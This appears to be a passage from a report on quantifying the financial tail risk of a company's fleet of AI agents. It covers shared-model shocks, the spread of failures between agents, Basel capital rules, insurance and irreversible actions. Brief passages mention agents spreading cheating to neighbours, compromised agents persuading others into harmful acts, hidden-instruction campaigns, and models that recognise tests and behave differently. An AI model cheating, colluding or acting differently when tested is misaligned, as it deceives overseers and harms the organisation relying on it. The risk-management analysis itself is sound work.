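The expected loss per agent is lower, at *Mp* + μ. The proof uses the fact that independent losses average out to μ per agent in a large group. The shock does not average out, because it hits every agent in the same year. If its probability is at most 1%, all the shock years fall within the worst 1% of years. They make up a share *p* / (1 − τ) of those years, and each adds *M* to the loss per agent.

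For the company, *M* is $3 million, *p* is about 0.01 and μ is $0.12 million. The floor is about $3.1 million per system, or $62 million for 20 systems, which matches the ES in the table. A single system has an ES of $3.4 million, so pooling 20 of them lowers the ES per system by only 7%, compared with 80% if they were independent. With 200 systems on the same model, the floor would still be $3.1 million each. The 99% VaR per system would fall toward $0.12 million as the company added systems, because the shock happens in 0.995% of years, just under the 1% that the VaR leaves out.

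The floor depends on how exposed the average agent is to the shock, and the theorem assumes this exposure stays constant as the fleet grows. Adding agents that use a different model would lower the floor per agent, but adding more agents that use the same model would not. Insurers have the same problem with their customers. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) argues that one massive cloud failure could produce many claims at once and so undermine the pooling of risk that insurance depends on.

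Nagaraj and Lee also simulated a fleet of 256 agents that handle customer sessions. They calculated the capital needed per agent to cover recoverable financial losses at the 99% level.

| Agents | Capital per agent |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | $2,245 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 |
| 256 agents on one shared model | $782 |

The expected loss was $59 per agent. A fleet sharing one model cost about five times as much to protect as a fleet of independent agents. Sharing a model greatly reduced the benefit of diversification but did not eliminate it. Nagaraj and Lee write that such a fleet earns essentially no benefit, but their figures show that it needs 65% less capital per agent than a single agent does. The parameters are again illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee say that calibrating them to real deployments is an unsolved problem, so the simulation does not show how large the gap would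 be for real agents.

### Bad years that hit some systems harder than others

A faulty update may break every system, but other shared causes, such as a wave of fraud or an unfamiliar invoice format, make failures more likely without making them certain. The one-factor model, which analysts also use for loans, suits these causes better. Each system gets a hidden score for the year,

√*r* × *F* + √(1 − *r*) × ε

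and it fails if the score falls below a threshold. *F* is a common factor, the same for all systems, and ε is each system's own luck. Both come from the normal bell curve, and *r* is the correlation between two systems' scores. Once *F* is known, the systems fail independently.

Suppose each of the company's systems has a 5% chance of a severe event in a year, which puts the threshold at −1.645. In a year when the common factor is as bad as it gets once a century (*F* = −2.33), the chance rises as follows:

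| Correlation *r* | Chance that each system fails | Average number of failures among 20 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1 | $3 million |
| 0.1 | 17% | 3.4 | $10 million |
| 0.2 | 25% | 5 | $15 million |
| 0.55 | 55% | 11 | $33 million |

Nagaraj and Lee used the last correlation, 0.55, for the attacks on their simulated fleet. Even at that correlation, nearly half of the systems survive an average once-in-a-century year. The one-factor model would therefore understate the danger of a shared component that takes down everything that depends on it. A company can include both shocks for faulty components and a common factor for gradual pressures in the same simulation.

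If each system has its own sensitivity to the factor, the model requires the company to estimate 20 sensitivities instead of 190 correlations between pairs of systems. Peters and colleagues note that some factors affect how often losses happen, some affect how much they cost and some affect both. For AI systems, a change in the law would mainly raise the cost of each loss, while weaker security could make losses both more frequent and more costly.

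Brunel used a one-factor model to find which inputs most affect the capital charge of a bank with very many cells. Raising the average correlation from 10% to 20% increased the charge by 62%, while letting the correlations vary realistically around a given average changed it by less than 2%. The company can therefore use one average correlation with little error, but it needs a good estimate of that average. Brunel concludes that, with so little data, dependence "appears as a subjective choice". The finding that variation around the average matters little may not carry over to AI systems, because Brunel's model links the cells with a Gaussian copula, which has no tail dependence.

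### When one failure causes the next

Failures can also spread from one agent to another without a common cause. Whether the spread stays small depends on the branching ratio *b*, the average number of other agents that a failing agent passes its failure to. If each agent's work reaches three others and each picks up the failure half the time, *b* is 1.5.

In Nagaraj and Lee's model, which borrows its mathematics from the study of epidemics, links between agents are random and the fleet is large. If *b* is below 1, each failure causes less than one more on average, and the outbreak dies out after a few agents. If *b* is above 1, the outbreak can reach a large share of the fleet, *S*, which satisfies

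*S* = 1 − *e*<sup>−*bS*</sup>

An agent with random links receives the failure from *bS* others on average, so the Poisson chance that it receives the failure from none, and therefore escapes, is *e*<sup>−*bS*</sup>. This chance must equal the share of the fleet that escapes, 1 − *S*, which gives the equation.

| Branching ratio *b* | Share of the fleet in a large outbreak |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | Close to 0% |
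| 1.2 | 31% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2 | 80% |

With *b* at 1.5, a large outbreak would reach about 12 of the company's 20 systems and cost about $35 million at $3 million each. The formula is only a rough guide for so few systems. A failure that starts at a random system leads to a large outbreak only 58% of the time, and otherwise it stays small.

Dividing the fleet into separate groups limits the damage. At a branching ratio of 2, an outbreak that starts in one place reaches 80% of an undivided fleet, 20% of one split into four groups and 5% of one split into 16. This protection fails if an attacker starts an outbreak in every group at once, or if the groups can still send each other messages, because a compromised agent can ask another agent to do something harmful. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, a technical route with a branching ratio of 0.8 and a persuasion route with 0.4 are each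 below the threshold of 1. Together they reach 1.2, and 31% of the fleet fails. Adding the ratios assumes that an agent persuaded to take a harmful action can also spread the technical fault. If it can't, neither route would cause a large outbreak.

Agents that respond to one another can create a common risk even when they share no model, prompt or tool. Nagaraj and Lee simulated agents that copy 10% of their peers' average behavior in normal conditions but 60% under stress, which occurs 3% of the time. The 95% ES of the average loss was about 70% above the expected loss, however many agents there were. Nagaraj and Lee call the assumption that agents copy one another more under stress a conjecture, and no experiment has tested it.

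Vaid's experiments with cheating agents offer a rough check on the spread formula. Each agent had six neighbors, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated. Multiplying these gives a branching ratio of 2.6, at which the formula predicts that cheating will reach about 90% of the network. It reached 30% on the first problem. The multiplication overstates the ratio, because an agent could have several cheating neighbors and the 44% reflects their combined influence. Vaid also ran only three rounds, planted 64 agents that always stayed honest, and arranged some networks as grids, where neighbors tend to share neighbors and a cheat reaches fewer new agents. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbors had, so not all of the cheating spread from the planted cheater.

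Nobody cheated on the second problem, so the company would need to measure the branching ratio on its own tasks. It could plant a harmless error in one system's output, such as a made-up order number in a test account, and count how many other systems repeat it.

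## Can the extreme-loss figures be trusted?

For more than a decade, large banks used the loss distribution approach to decide how much capital to hold against operational losses, until regulators stopped accepting the results for that purpose. The banks had far more loss data than any company running AI systems has today, so their experience is the best available test of the method.

### Why regulators gave up on banks' own models

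Basel II gave banks three ways to calculate capital for operational risk. The simplest set capital at 15% of a bank's average gross income over three years, and another applied a rate of 12% to 18% to the income of each business line. The third, the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA), let a bank use its own model if it could show that the model was accurate. American regulators required the largest banks to use the AMA.

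The Basel Committee became dissatisfied with all three methods. *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2016) describes its reasons. Gross income turned out to be a poor guide to operational risk. Losses became larger and more frequent during and after the 2008 financial crisis, yet capital under the two income-based methods stayed level or fell. Under the AMA, banks made such different modeling choices that supervisors could not easily compare the results or tell whether a bank had less capital because it had less risk or because its model was more lenient.

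In 2016 the Committee proposed replacing all three methods with one formula, the Standardised Measurement Approach. For banks above a certain size, in millions of euros, it was

capital = 110 + (*B* − 110) × ln(*e* − 1 + *L*/*B*)

*B* depends on the bank's volume of business. *L* depends on its losses over the past ten years. It is 7 times the average yearly loss, plus 7 times the average yearly loss from events above €10 million, plus 5 times the average yearly loss from events above €100 million. If *L* equals *B*, the logarithm is 1 and the capital is *B*.

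Suppose a bank's volume makes *B* €260 million, and it loses €20 million a year in events of less than €10 million each. *L* is then €140 million and the capital €232 million. One additional loss of €200 million raises *L* to €520 million and the capital to €307 million. The capital stays higher for ten years and drops when the loss leaves the record, whether or not the bank has become safer.

Peters and colleagues simulated 1,000 years of losses for banks whose risks never changed. Under the formula, a bank's capital could more than double from one year to the next, and one bank could hold more than twice as much as another with identical risks. The formula is also based on the method it was meant to replace. To develop its predecessor, the Committee fitted severity distributions to many banks' losses, assumed Poisson frequency, calculated the 99.9% VaR with the single-loss approximation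 and then fitted a curve to the results. Every bank now uses the same modeling assumptions, so the figures are comparable but not necessarily accurate.

International rules replaced the AMA with a revised standard formula in 2023 because internal models had produced such diverse results, according to *Modeling dependency between operational risk losses and macroeconomic variables*. The United States is following with a proposal that the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued on March 19, 2026. It would set a single set of capital requirements for the largest banks, called the "expanded risk-based approach" (Federal Reserve, *Fact Sheet on Proposals*, 2026). This would eliminate the approaches that rely on banks' internal models and use a standard method for operational risk, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). That method is based on a bank's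 business volume (OCC, 2026).

The proposal was not yet final in the first week of December 2026. Schroeder (2026) reported in *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected a vote that month. Gayed (2026) gives the date as December 10 in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*.

The same proposal keeps the models-based approach for market risk, the risk of losses from price changes, in revised form. One difference is that a bank can catch a bad model sooner for market risk than for operational risk. A trading model can make a forecast every day, so a bank can compare about 250 forecasts a year with what happened. A 99.9% VaR for yearly operational losses is a level that losses should exceed only once in a thousand years. The invented company has about one severe AI failure a year, which puts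 it much closer to the operational-risk case.

### What a small change in sigma does

In the company's model, severe events have a median cost of $1 million and a sigma of 1.5. Raising sigma to 2.0 leaves the median unchanged but spreads costs more widely. The VaR figures below use the single-loss approximation.

| | Sigma 1.5 | Sigma 2.0 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost of a severe event | $1 million | $1 million | None |
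| Expected loss per year | $3.1 million | $7.4 million | 2.4 times |
| 99% VaR | $33 million | $105 million | 3.2 times |
| 99.9% VaR | $103 million | $483 million | 4.7 times |

Figures further into the tail depend more on sigma. Frequency matters much less. Doubling the number of severe events would raise the 99.9% VaR only from $103 million to $139 million.

The company could not tell which column is right from ten years of records, which would contain about ten severe events. If the true sigma were 1.5, an estimate from ten events would fall between 0.91 and 2.06 nine times out of ten. Even with the median exactly right, the company's estimate of its 99.9% VaR would range from $17 million to $576 million over that interval. A statistical test that wrongly rejects 1.5 in 5% of cases and misses a true 2.0 in 20% needs about 37 events, or 37 years of records at one event a year. Twenty similar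 companies could collect that many in under two years by pooling their records, provided that their severe losses followed the same distribution.

Even with 37 events, the company could determine only the value of sigma, not whether the lognormal is the right curve. The generalized Pareto distribution with the same median and ξ = 1 gives a 99.9% VaR of $999 million. The two curves differ mainly in extreme events, which the company will almost never record.

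### Errors in both directions

Opdyke (2014), in *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness*, studied how this uncertainty affected banks. Opdyke simulated loss records from a known distribution, estimated the capital from each record and compared the estimates with the true capital. In one realistic example, the true capital was $391 million, but 1,000 estimates averaged $640 million, with a standard deviation of more than $834 million. The simulated data were ideal, with every loss independent and drawn from the same distribution.

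The upward bias arises because VaR rises faster and faster as sigma increases, so overestimating sigma raises VaR by more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. If two companies both have a true sigma of 1.5, and one estimates 1.0 while the other estimates 2.0, their estimates of sigma are right on average. But their VaRs are $22 million and $483 million, which average $253 million instead of the correct $103 million. This effect is known as Jensen's inequality.

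With ten severe events, a company would be slightly more likely to understate its VaR than to overstate it, because about 56% of estimates of sigma would be below the true value. The average is too high because the overstatements would be much larger than the understatements, so a high average does not make any one company's figure safely cautious.

Opdyke developed a corrected estimator that removes most of the bias and makes the estimates more precise. It also makes them less sensitive to losses that are not independent or do not come from one unchanging distribution, a problem Opdyke says affects nearly all operational loss data. The problem would be worse for a company's AI losses, because its records would mix several versions of each system. The correction makes better use of the data but cannot supply information about events the company has not yet had.

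Other errors push the figure down. *Bayesian Extreme Value Theory with Hawkes-AR-Gumbel Dependence for Extreme CVaR Estimation* (2026) found that the standard loss distribution approach understates ES (also called CVaR) by about 40% at the 99.995% level, which is the average loss across the worst 1 in 20,000 years. Periods of stress make losses more frequent and larger, but the standard approach treats frequency and size as independent. Linking them through a shared, normally distributed factor helped at moderate levels but did not improve the extreme figure. The 40% is a model estimate, and no loss record is long enough to check it. The company therefore cannot correct its VaR just by lowering it to allow for Opdyke's bias.

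### The case for keeping the models

Critics of the Basel formula accepted many of these faults and still wanted to keep internal models. *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach (2016)* concedes that the AMA has serious problems but calls its replacement a "material step backward". Its main argument is that internal models give banks a stronger incentive to improve their controls, because a forward-looking model can reflect improvements that a formula based on past losses and business volume is slow to reward. Peters and colleagues recommended standardizing how banks build their models instead of abolishing the models. Briceño Cruzado (2025), in *Standardized Measurement Approach (SMA) vs Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)*, mostly restates the earlier case, reaching the same conclusion from the same list of the formula's weaknesses.

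Many banks have kept their models for other purposes. *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA*, a Risk.net article, reports that banks were moving the models to Pillar 2, the part of the Basel rules under which a bank assesses its own capital needs and its supervisor reviews the assessment. ORX (2024), an association of financial firms that share data on operational losses, found that many banks were adapting them to day-to-day risk management. Banks' continued use of the models shows that they find them helpful, but not that the extreme figures are right. Banks often set their internal capital at an even more extreme level, typically 99.97% according to Opdyke. At that level, the company's VaR would be $172 million with a sigma of 1.5 and $956 million with a sigma of 2.0.

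The argument about incentives is more reliable, because a comparison between two versions of a system can be right even when the estimated total is badly wrong. In the earlier example, halving the cost of every event halves the 99.9% VaR at either value of sigma, while halving the number of events cuts it by 27% if sigma is 1.5 and by 35% if it is 2.0. The company can therefore be fairly confident that limiting costs reduces losses in its worst years more than preventing the same share of events, even though it does not know whether those years would cost $100 million or $500 million. This conclusion assumes that each measure affects large and small events equally.

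The regulators' main complaint, that the figures aren't comparable, also matters less to a single company. Supervisors need comparable figures because they set minimum capital for many banks. The company only has to compare its own systems, using the same assumptions throughout. It also couldn't adopt the standard formula, because the Committee calibrated it to banks' losses and nobody has calibrated a version for AI losses.

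### Can a reserve cover AI harm?

Nagaraj and Lee, economists in the Federal Reserve system writing in a personal capacity, raise the more basic objection that nothing plays the role of capital for the harm AI agents do, so a better estimate of the tail would not tell a company how much to set aside. Their reasons are that the harms have no common unit, that the controls limiting them are not interchangeable the way money is, and that some harm cannot be undone. They also argue that attackers adapt to defenses, so past losses are a poor guide to future ones.

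A bank's credit model attributes many bad years to the economy, which does not react to the bank's controls, so past default rates help predict future ones. Attackers, however, do react to controls. Suppose fraudsters steal $5,000 from a company ten times a year, six times through refunds that it could reverse and four times through instant transfers that it could not. New monitoring then lets the company recover all the stolen refunds. A model that assumes the pattern of attacks stays the same forecasts that the yearly loss will fall from $50,000 to $20,000. If the fraudsters switch entirely to transfers and succeed as often, the company still loses $50,000 a year.

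This is a good reason to distrust a forecast made after a change in defenses, but it is not specific to AI. Fraud by outsiders is one of Basel's seven types of operational loss, and banks fitted loss distributions to it for years. Nagaraj and Lee themselves write that the loss distribution approach suits rare, severe agent failures better than credit models do. Banking has no equivalent, however, to an AI model that may recognize a test and behave differently during it. This makes failure rates taken from tests less reliable but does not affect records of actual losses. On misuse, Srivastava's position is that a test result holds only for the version tested and the testers' level of effort, because the number of attempts changes with the system and its controls.

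The lack of a common unit matters less when a company decides how much cash to hold than when it decides whether a system is acceptable. If an agent leaks 10,000 customer records and the company pays $150 per customer in notices and settlements, a $1.5 million reserve covers the cost. The reserve doesn't measure the customers' loss of privacy, which remains after the company has paid.

Nagaraj and Lee add that controls such as human review, spending caps and the ability to reverse actions protect an organization from agents' harm, and that one control cannot replace another. For example, reviewers' time cannot restore a deleted database. But this argument does not apply to money, since the same dollar can pay a fine, a refund or a repair bill. The company therefore needs to decide separately which controls each harm requires and how much cash to keep for the costs that remain.

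Some harm is irreversible, but capital is still useful because its purpose is to keep the organization in business afterward. More capital might have kept Barings open in 1995, for example, even though it would not have reversed any trades. Nagaraj and Lee calculated capital per agent only for recoverable financial losses, but an organization also has to pay the bills from irreversible harm.

Their strongest result is a proof that if an organization sets a strict limit on irreversible harm, detection and recovery cannot bring a system that exceeds the limit within it. As a simplified example, suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of permanently deleting the company's customer records, and the board will accept 0.1%. Faster detection would not lower the chance, because the records would already be gone, but removing the agent's permission to delete them would reduce the chance to zero.

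The proof assumes that human review cannot intercept the irreversible action. That is reasonable for an agent that acts within seconds and reports afterwards, but wrong for a system that must wait for a clerk's approval before deleting anything. If the clerk stopped 95% of wrongful deletions, the chance would fall to 0.05% and the system would meet the board's limit. Review can therefore work only if it comes before the action, and the company can usually choose when it happens.

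Together, these objections are a good argument against treating a reserve as permission to run a dangerous system, but they do not show that estimating the company's financial losses is pointless. The uncertainty about sigma is the bigger obstacle to estimating those losses.

### Ranges instead of a single figure

The simplest response to an uncertain input is to calculate the result for every plausible value. Ten severe events could not rule out a sigma of 1.0 or 2.0, and the company's earlier estimate of frequency had a 90% range of about 0.3 to 1.9 severe events a year. The 99.9% VaR, again by the single-loss approximation and with the median cost fixed at $1 million, is then:

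| Severe events a year | Sigma 1.0 | Sigma 1.5 | Sigma 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $15 million | $59 million | $227 million |
| 1.0 | $22 million | $103 million | $483 million |
| 1.9 | $26 million | $136 million | $700 million |

The highest figure in the table is about 47 times the lowest. The corner figures are less plausible than the middle ones because each combines two unlikely values, but even the middle row covers a factor of 22. A board that sees only "$103 million" would reasonably assume that the figure is much firmer than it is. Better evidence would help most for the input that varies along each row, because it changes the result far more than the input that varies down each column.

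### Ceilings when the dependence is unknown

Shared failures add a second kind of uncertainty, which the company can limit without estimating any correlation. The sum of the systems' separate ES figures is a ceiling on the total ES, and therefore on the total VaR, because VaR never exceeds ES at the same level.

The ceiling on the 99% ES for all 20 systems was $67 million when every severe event cost exactly $3 million. With lognormal costs and a sigma of 1.5, each system has a 99% ES of about $11.5 million, so the ceiling is about $230 million, compared with roughly $70 million if the systems fail independently. With a sigma of 2.0, the ceiling rises to about $650 million. Because the ceiling is the sum of the separate systems' ES values, it is only as reliable as those estimates, and heavier tails in them raise it.

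Srivastava gives a similar rule for expected losses that may overlap, such as fraud that exploits a faulty release. If one category has an expected loss of $1 million and the other $500,000, the combined expected loss is $1 million if the smaller loss falls entirely within the larger, $1.5 million if they never overlap, and otherwise somewhere in between. Adding the two is the safe choice when the overlap is unknown.

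### Scenarios without probabilities

A stress scenario estimates the cost of one severe event without assigning it a probability, so it doesn't depend on the tail of the distribution. Srivastava requires at least one for every system with authority to act at scale, and for every possible consequence that is severe or irreversible. The scenarios must include the failure of a shared component. Without them, the claim that the organization could withstand a severe event counts as unresolved, however low the expected loss.

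The result is easy to check because each assumption is visible, and readers don't have to agree on sigma. The faulty update described earlier, which ran in all 20 systems for five days, cost the company almost $7 million. Anyone who thinks five days is too optimistic can replace it with 30 and get about $41 million.

In reverse stress testing, which bank supervisors also use, the analyst starts with the organization's failure and works out what would have to happen to cause it. Nagaraj and Lee recommend it for AI agents because analysts cannot list all the dangerous scenarios in advance. Suppose the company could survive a loss of at most $50 million. The same faulty update would reach that limit if it ran unnoticed for about 36 days, or for five days if each harmful error cost about $3,650 instead of $500. The company can then look for systems where either could happen, such as those that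 make large payments or whose errors customers would be slow to report.

Nagaraj and Lee also describe a formal way to combine scenarios. For each kind of attack, the analyst subtracts from the expected loss a penalty that reflects how expensive the attack would be to carry out. The risk figure is the highest result. Suppose ordinary fraud costs the company $4 million a year with no penalty, a campaign of hidden instructions against all 20 systems costs $12 million with a $3 million penalty, and an attack on the supplier's model costs $60 million with a $55 million penalty. The results are $4 million, $9 million and $5 million, so the risk figure is $9 million. If attackers' tools became cheaper and the last penalty fell to $40 million, the figure would rise to $20 million. The penalties are judgments, but the method at least requires the organization to state them and revise them as attacks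 get cheaper.

All of these methods miss losses from scenarios nobody thought of, whereas a probability distribution can include a $100 million loss without anyone identifying its cause. Scenario costs also can't be added up into a yearly total, because the scenarios have no frequencies.

### When to leave the tail figure out

Srivastava's rule is not to report a VaR or ES without a defensible loss distribution, but the rule includes no numerical test for "defensible". A workable test is whether the figure stays roughly the same under every assumption that the evidence does not rule out.

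The invoice system's ordinary errors could pass that test. One year's records give their frequency to within about 20%, and the cost of each error is modest and well documented. The company would still have to measure how strongly the errors cluster before calculating a 99% VaR. Severe events across the 20 systems fail the test, because plausible inputs change the 99.9% VaR by a factor of 47. The 99% VaR is less sensitive, but it still triples when sigma rises from 1.5 to 2.0.

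A drawback of the rule is that a board may read a missing figure as a sign that there is nothing to report, which a wide range would at least prevent. Srivastava addresses this by requiring every record of remaining risk to contain either an upper bound or an explicit statement that no estimate is possible, but acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether the framework improves decisions. For severe events, the company's entry under 99.9% VaR would read "not estimated", followed by the $7 million and $41 million scenarios, the 36 days it would take to reach $50 million, and the assumptions behind each.

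## What decisions can the estimate support?

The model can help compare options, such as which system to fix first or whether to pay for a second supplier, even though the company's total risk is so uncertain. It can settle a comparison if the same option comes out better under every plausible set of inputs.

### Which system to fix first

A system's contribution to ES is its average loss in the company's worst years. For the 99% ES, the analyst takes the worst 1% of simulated years and averages each system's losses over those years. These contributions add up to the company's ES, but the systems' separate ES figures usually don't.

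In this invented example, two of the company's 20 systems differ from the rest. A large one runs on its own model and loses $6 million per severe event. A small one runs on the shared language model and loses $1 million per severe event. The other 18 also use the shared model and each lose $3 million per severe event. Every system has 0.05 severe events a year, and once in 100 years a fault in the shared model makes all 19 systems that use it fail.

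| | Large system, own model | Small system, shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $0.30 million | $0.05 million |
| 99% ES on its own | $6.7 million | $1.1 million |
| Contribution to the company's 95% ES | $2.37 million | $0.26 million |
| Contribution to the company's 99% ES | $0.34 million | $1.04 million |

Assessed separately, the large system is six times as risky as the small one. But the shared model fails in almost all of the company's worst 1% of years. When it fails, the small system always fails too, while the large system fails no more often than usual, so the small system contributes three times as much as the large one to the 99% expected shortfall (ES). The shared model fails in only a fifth of the worst 5% of years, and the large system contributes nine times as much as the small one to the 95% ES.

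The ranking also depends on how often the shared model fails. If it failed once in 200 years instead of once in 100, the large system would contribute about $2.6 million to the 99% ES and the small one $0.6 million. The company cannot tell those two rates apart, so it should not rely on one ranking. It could rank its systems once by their losses in ordinary bad years and again by what each would lose if a shared component failed, then prioritize any system near the top of either list.

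The two lists imply different repairs. Fixing the small system's own faults would cut its contribution to the 99% ES by only about 4%, because the rest comes from the shared model. A payment limit or a different model would reduce that contribution much more.

### Whether to pay for a second supplier

Suppose all 20 systems again lose $3 million per severe event, and the company moves 10 of them to a second supplier. Each supplier has a shock once in 100 years, independently of the other. The table also shows the results if half of each supplier's shocks hit both, and if the company used four suppliers.

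| Arrangement | Chance of a shock in a year | Systems hit | 99% VaR | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 1% | 20 | $18 million | $62 million |
| Two independent suppliers | 2% | 10 | $33 million | $35 million |
| Two suppliers, half of shocks in common | 1.5% | 10 or 20 | $33 million | $49 million |
| Four independent suppliers | 4% | 5 | $18 million | $22 million |

With two independent suppliers, a shock costs $30 million instead of $60 million but happens twice as often. Separate failures, and the rare year with two shocks, add about $5 million in the worst 1% of years, bringing the ES to $35 million. The expected loss stays at $3 million in every row because each system still has 0.05 severe events a year.

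Adding a second supplier raises the 99% VaR from $18 million to $33 million. Shocks with one supplier are just rare enough to fall outside the 99% VaR, but a second supplier makes them frequent enough to be included. A board that looked only at VaR would reject the second supplier, even though it nearly halves the cost of the worst years.

A second supplier also costs money, because the company has to test two models, maintain two sets of prompts and perhaps give up a volume discount. The new model might make more everyday mistakes. If it raised the harmful-error rate from 0.02% to 0.03% in the 10 systems that switched to it, the company would have 500 more harmful errors a year and lose another $250,000.

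Since the expected loss does not fall, these costs have to be justified by smaller losses in bad years. One way to value that reduction is by how much the company saves from holding a smaller reserve. Suppose the reserve equals the company's 99% ES and costs 5% a year to hold. The second supplier then saves about $1.35 million a year if the suppliers are independent, and $650,000 if half of their shocks are shared. An extra cost of $1 million a year would be worth paying only in the first case.

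Full independence is doubtful because models from different suppliers make related mistakes, and the suppliers may rent the same computing centers. The company might also connect to both through one program. Before signing, it can run both models on the same cases and ask each supplier what it depends on. Moving 10 systems lowers the ES unless every shock is shared, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain, but its size is not. The proportional saving would be smaller with the lognormal costs of the earlier model.

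Which 10 systems the organization moves also matters. If the purchasing and invoice systems use different suppliers' models, a single fault is less likely to cause both a wrong order and a wrong approval.

### How much to let a system do

Companies often limit the chance of harm per decision or per customer session. A limit that looks strict can still allow a lot of harm at high volume. Nagaraj and Lee simulated an agent that can make irreversible money transfers. With human review, the chance of a harmful transfer was about 0.00066 per session, below their limit of 0.001. Over a million sessions a year, that is about 660 harmful transfers, and the limit would allow 1,000. At $80,000 each, the median in the simulation, 660 transfers would cost about $53 million.

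Starting with a yearly number and working backwards is safer. Suppose the invented company would accept one irreversible event in 100 years, and its systems make 10 million decisions a year. The chance per decision must then be no higher than one in a billion. Confirming that by testing would take about 3 billion trials without a failure. The company can meet such a limit only through the design of the system, for example by withholding a permission.

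The table compares the options for Nagaraj and Lee's agent. The first row is their result, and the others apply simple multiplication to it.

| Control | Irreversible events a year | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Review alone | 660 | Reviewers' time |
| A second, independent review as good as the first | 66 | Twice the reviewers' time |
| Review, with volume capped at 10,000 sessions | 7 | 99% of the agent's work |
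| Review, with 99% of the dangerous transfers blocked | 7 | Most of the agent's power to send such transfers |
| No power to send such transfers | 0 | All of that power |

In the simulation, a reviewer who sees a harmful action stops it nine times out of ten, so hiring more people to do the same review cannot reduce the figure much below 660. A second review helps only if the two reviewers miss different cases. A cap on volume reduces harmful and useful work equally, so using one to control a single dangerous action sacrifices a lot of useful work.

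Nagaraj and Lee also calculated the cheapest mix of controls that would meet all their limits. It blocked 99% of the dangerous transfers, even though blocking was the most expensive control per unit. Blocking 90% would have been enough to meet the limit of 0.001 on the chance of a catastrophe, but meeting the limit of $2,500 on the 99% ES per session required blocking 99%, because the ES reflects how much each catastrophe costs as well as how often one happens. Like their proof, this calculation assumes that review cannot stop an irreversible action, which favors blocking. They note that other parameter values could make the limit on probability the stricter one.

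If the company blocks the agent, it still has to make the transfers. Nagaraj and Lee suggest sending irreversible actions through a separate route that does not use an agent and has its own authorization. If clerks take over the transfers, they will also make mistakes, so the company should measure their error rate rather than count the risk as zero.

Per-session limits also don't control shared failures. When Nagaraj and Lee raised the correlation between sessions from 0.55 to 0.80, none of their per-session limits was exceeded, because correlation changes how many sessions fail together, not how often each one fails. They recommend a second set of limits for the whole fleet.

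For faulty updates, whose costs the company can usually recover from, it should limit how many systems change at once. The faulty update described earlier cost almost $7 million when it ran in all 20 systems for five days. If the company had tried it in two systems first and found the fault in the same five days, it would have lost about $0.7 million. Updating in stages is possible only if the supplier lets customers keep the old version in the meantime.

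### What insurance will pay for

Insurers sell cover for AI failures, but their limits fall short of a $60 million shock. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements up to mid-2026. Armilla, a specialist AI insurer, offers up to $25 million, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million.

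Insurers took a recognizable position on 461 combinations of threat and product. They claimed to cover the threat in 53% of these and excluded it in 20%. In the remaining 27%, the policy neither named AI nor ruled it out, which insurers call silent coverage. Leung and colleagues relied mostly on marketing pages and public filings rather than signed contracts, so they treat the 53% as an upper bound. Trout and colleagues report that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents still comes from silent coverage in ordinary cyber, professional and general liability policies.

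| Loss | Insurers' public position, mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| A model invents a false answer | Eight products claim to cover it |
| A model's accuracy declines over time | Several products cover it, including a performance guarantee that Munich Re has sold since 2018 |
| Criminals imitate an executive on video | Coalition covers the cost of responding, while cover for the stolen money depends on the wording of the crime policy |
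| Staff use AI tools without permission | No product claims to cover it, and several exclude it |
| One supplier's model fails for many customers | No product covers the combined losses |

Silent coverage is shrinking. Since January 1, 2026, American insurers that use Verisk's standard forms have been able to add an exclusion for generative AI to general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a broader exclusion for directors' liability, professional liability and fiduciary policies, which Leung and colleagues judge would remove cover for 39 of the 55 threats. A company that renews a policy without reading the new wording could lose cover it has relied on for years. Demand for cover is probably rising, since American lawsuits over generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a finding by Gallagher Re and MIT cited in American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model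 risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

The invented company's most important question is whether a policy covers failures that start at its model supplier. Leung and colleagues found that AIUC's policy and standard cyber policies don't settle this for an individual customer. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for AIUC, advise insurers to exclude losses from such failures for now, so buyers will probably see this exclusion.

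Suppose the company buys $25 million of yearly cover with no deductible. Its 99% expected shortfall falls from $62 million to about $37 million if the policy covers supplier failures, but only to about $60 million if it excludes them. With the exclusion, the insurer would still pay about $2.4 million of the company's $3 million expected loss, so the company would mainly be insuring losses it could afford while remaining exposed to a supplier failure, the loss that threatens it.

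The payout also depends on how the policy defines an event. Suppose instead that the policy covers supplier failures, with a $5 million deductible and a $25 million limit for each event. If the insurer treats the $60 million shock as one event, it pays $25 million. If it treats the shock as 20 events of $3 million, it pays nothing because each loss is below the deductible. Without the deductible, the insurer would still pay $25 million for one event but would pay the full $60 million for 20 events, unless the policy also capped the yearly total.

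Before it buys a policy, the company should therefore describe its largest scenario to the insurer and ask for written answers on whether the policy covers a faulty supplier update, how many events the update would count as, and which policy pays first if several apply. Trout and colleagues expect total cover for large companies to reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers share incident data. Until then, the company has to plan to cover a severe shared failure mostly from its own resources.

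### What supervisors ask about the total

On April 17, 2026, the OCC rescinded the 2011 US guidance on model risk, for years the main reference for banks, and issued a replacement together with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. The 2011 guidance asked banks to assess model risk both one model at a time and in aggregate, according to the consulting firm Management Solutions, and the new guidance keeps that principle.

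The Federal Reserve's new guidance also counts interactions between models toward aggregate risk. Under the guidance, a good model inventory contains enough information to understand both individual and aggregate risk. The same principles apply to models bought from outside suppliers, even when the supplier keeps the details secret. The agencies wrote the guidance mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

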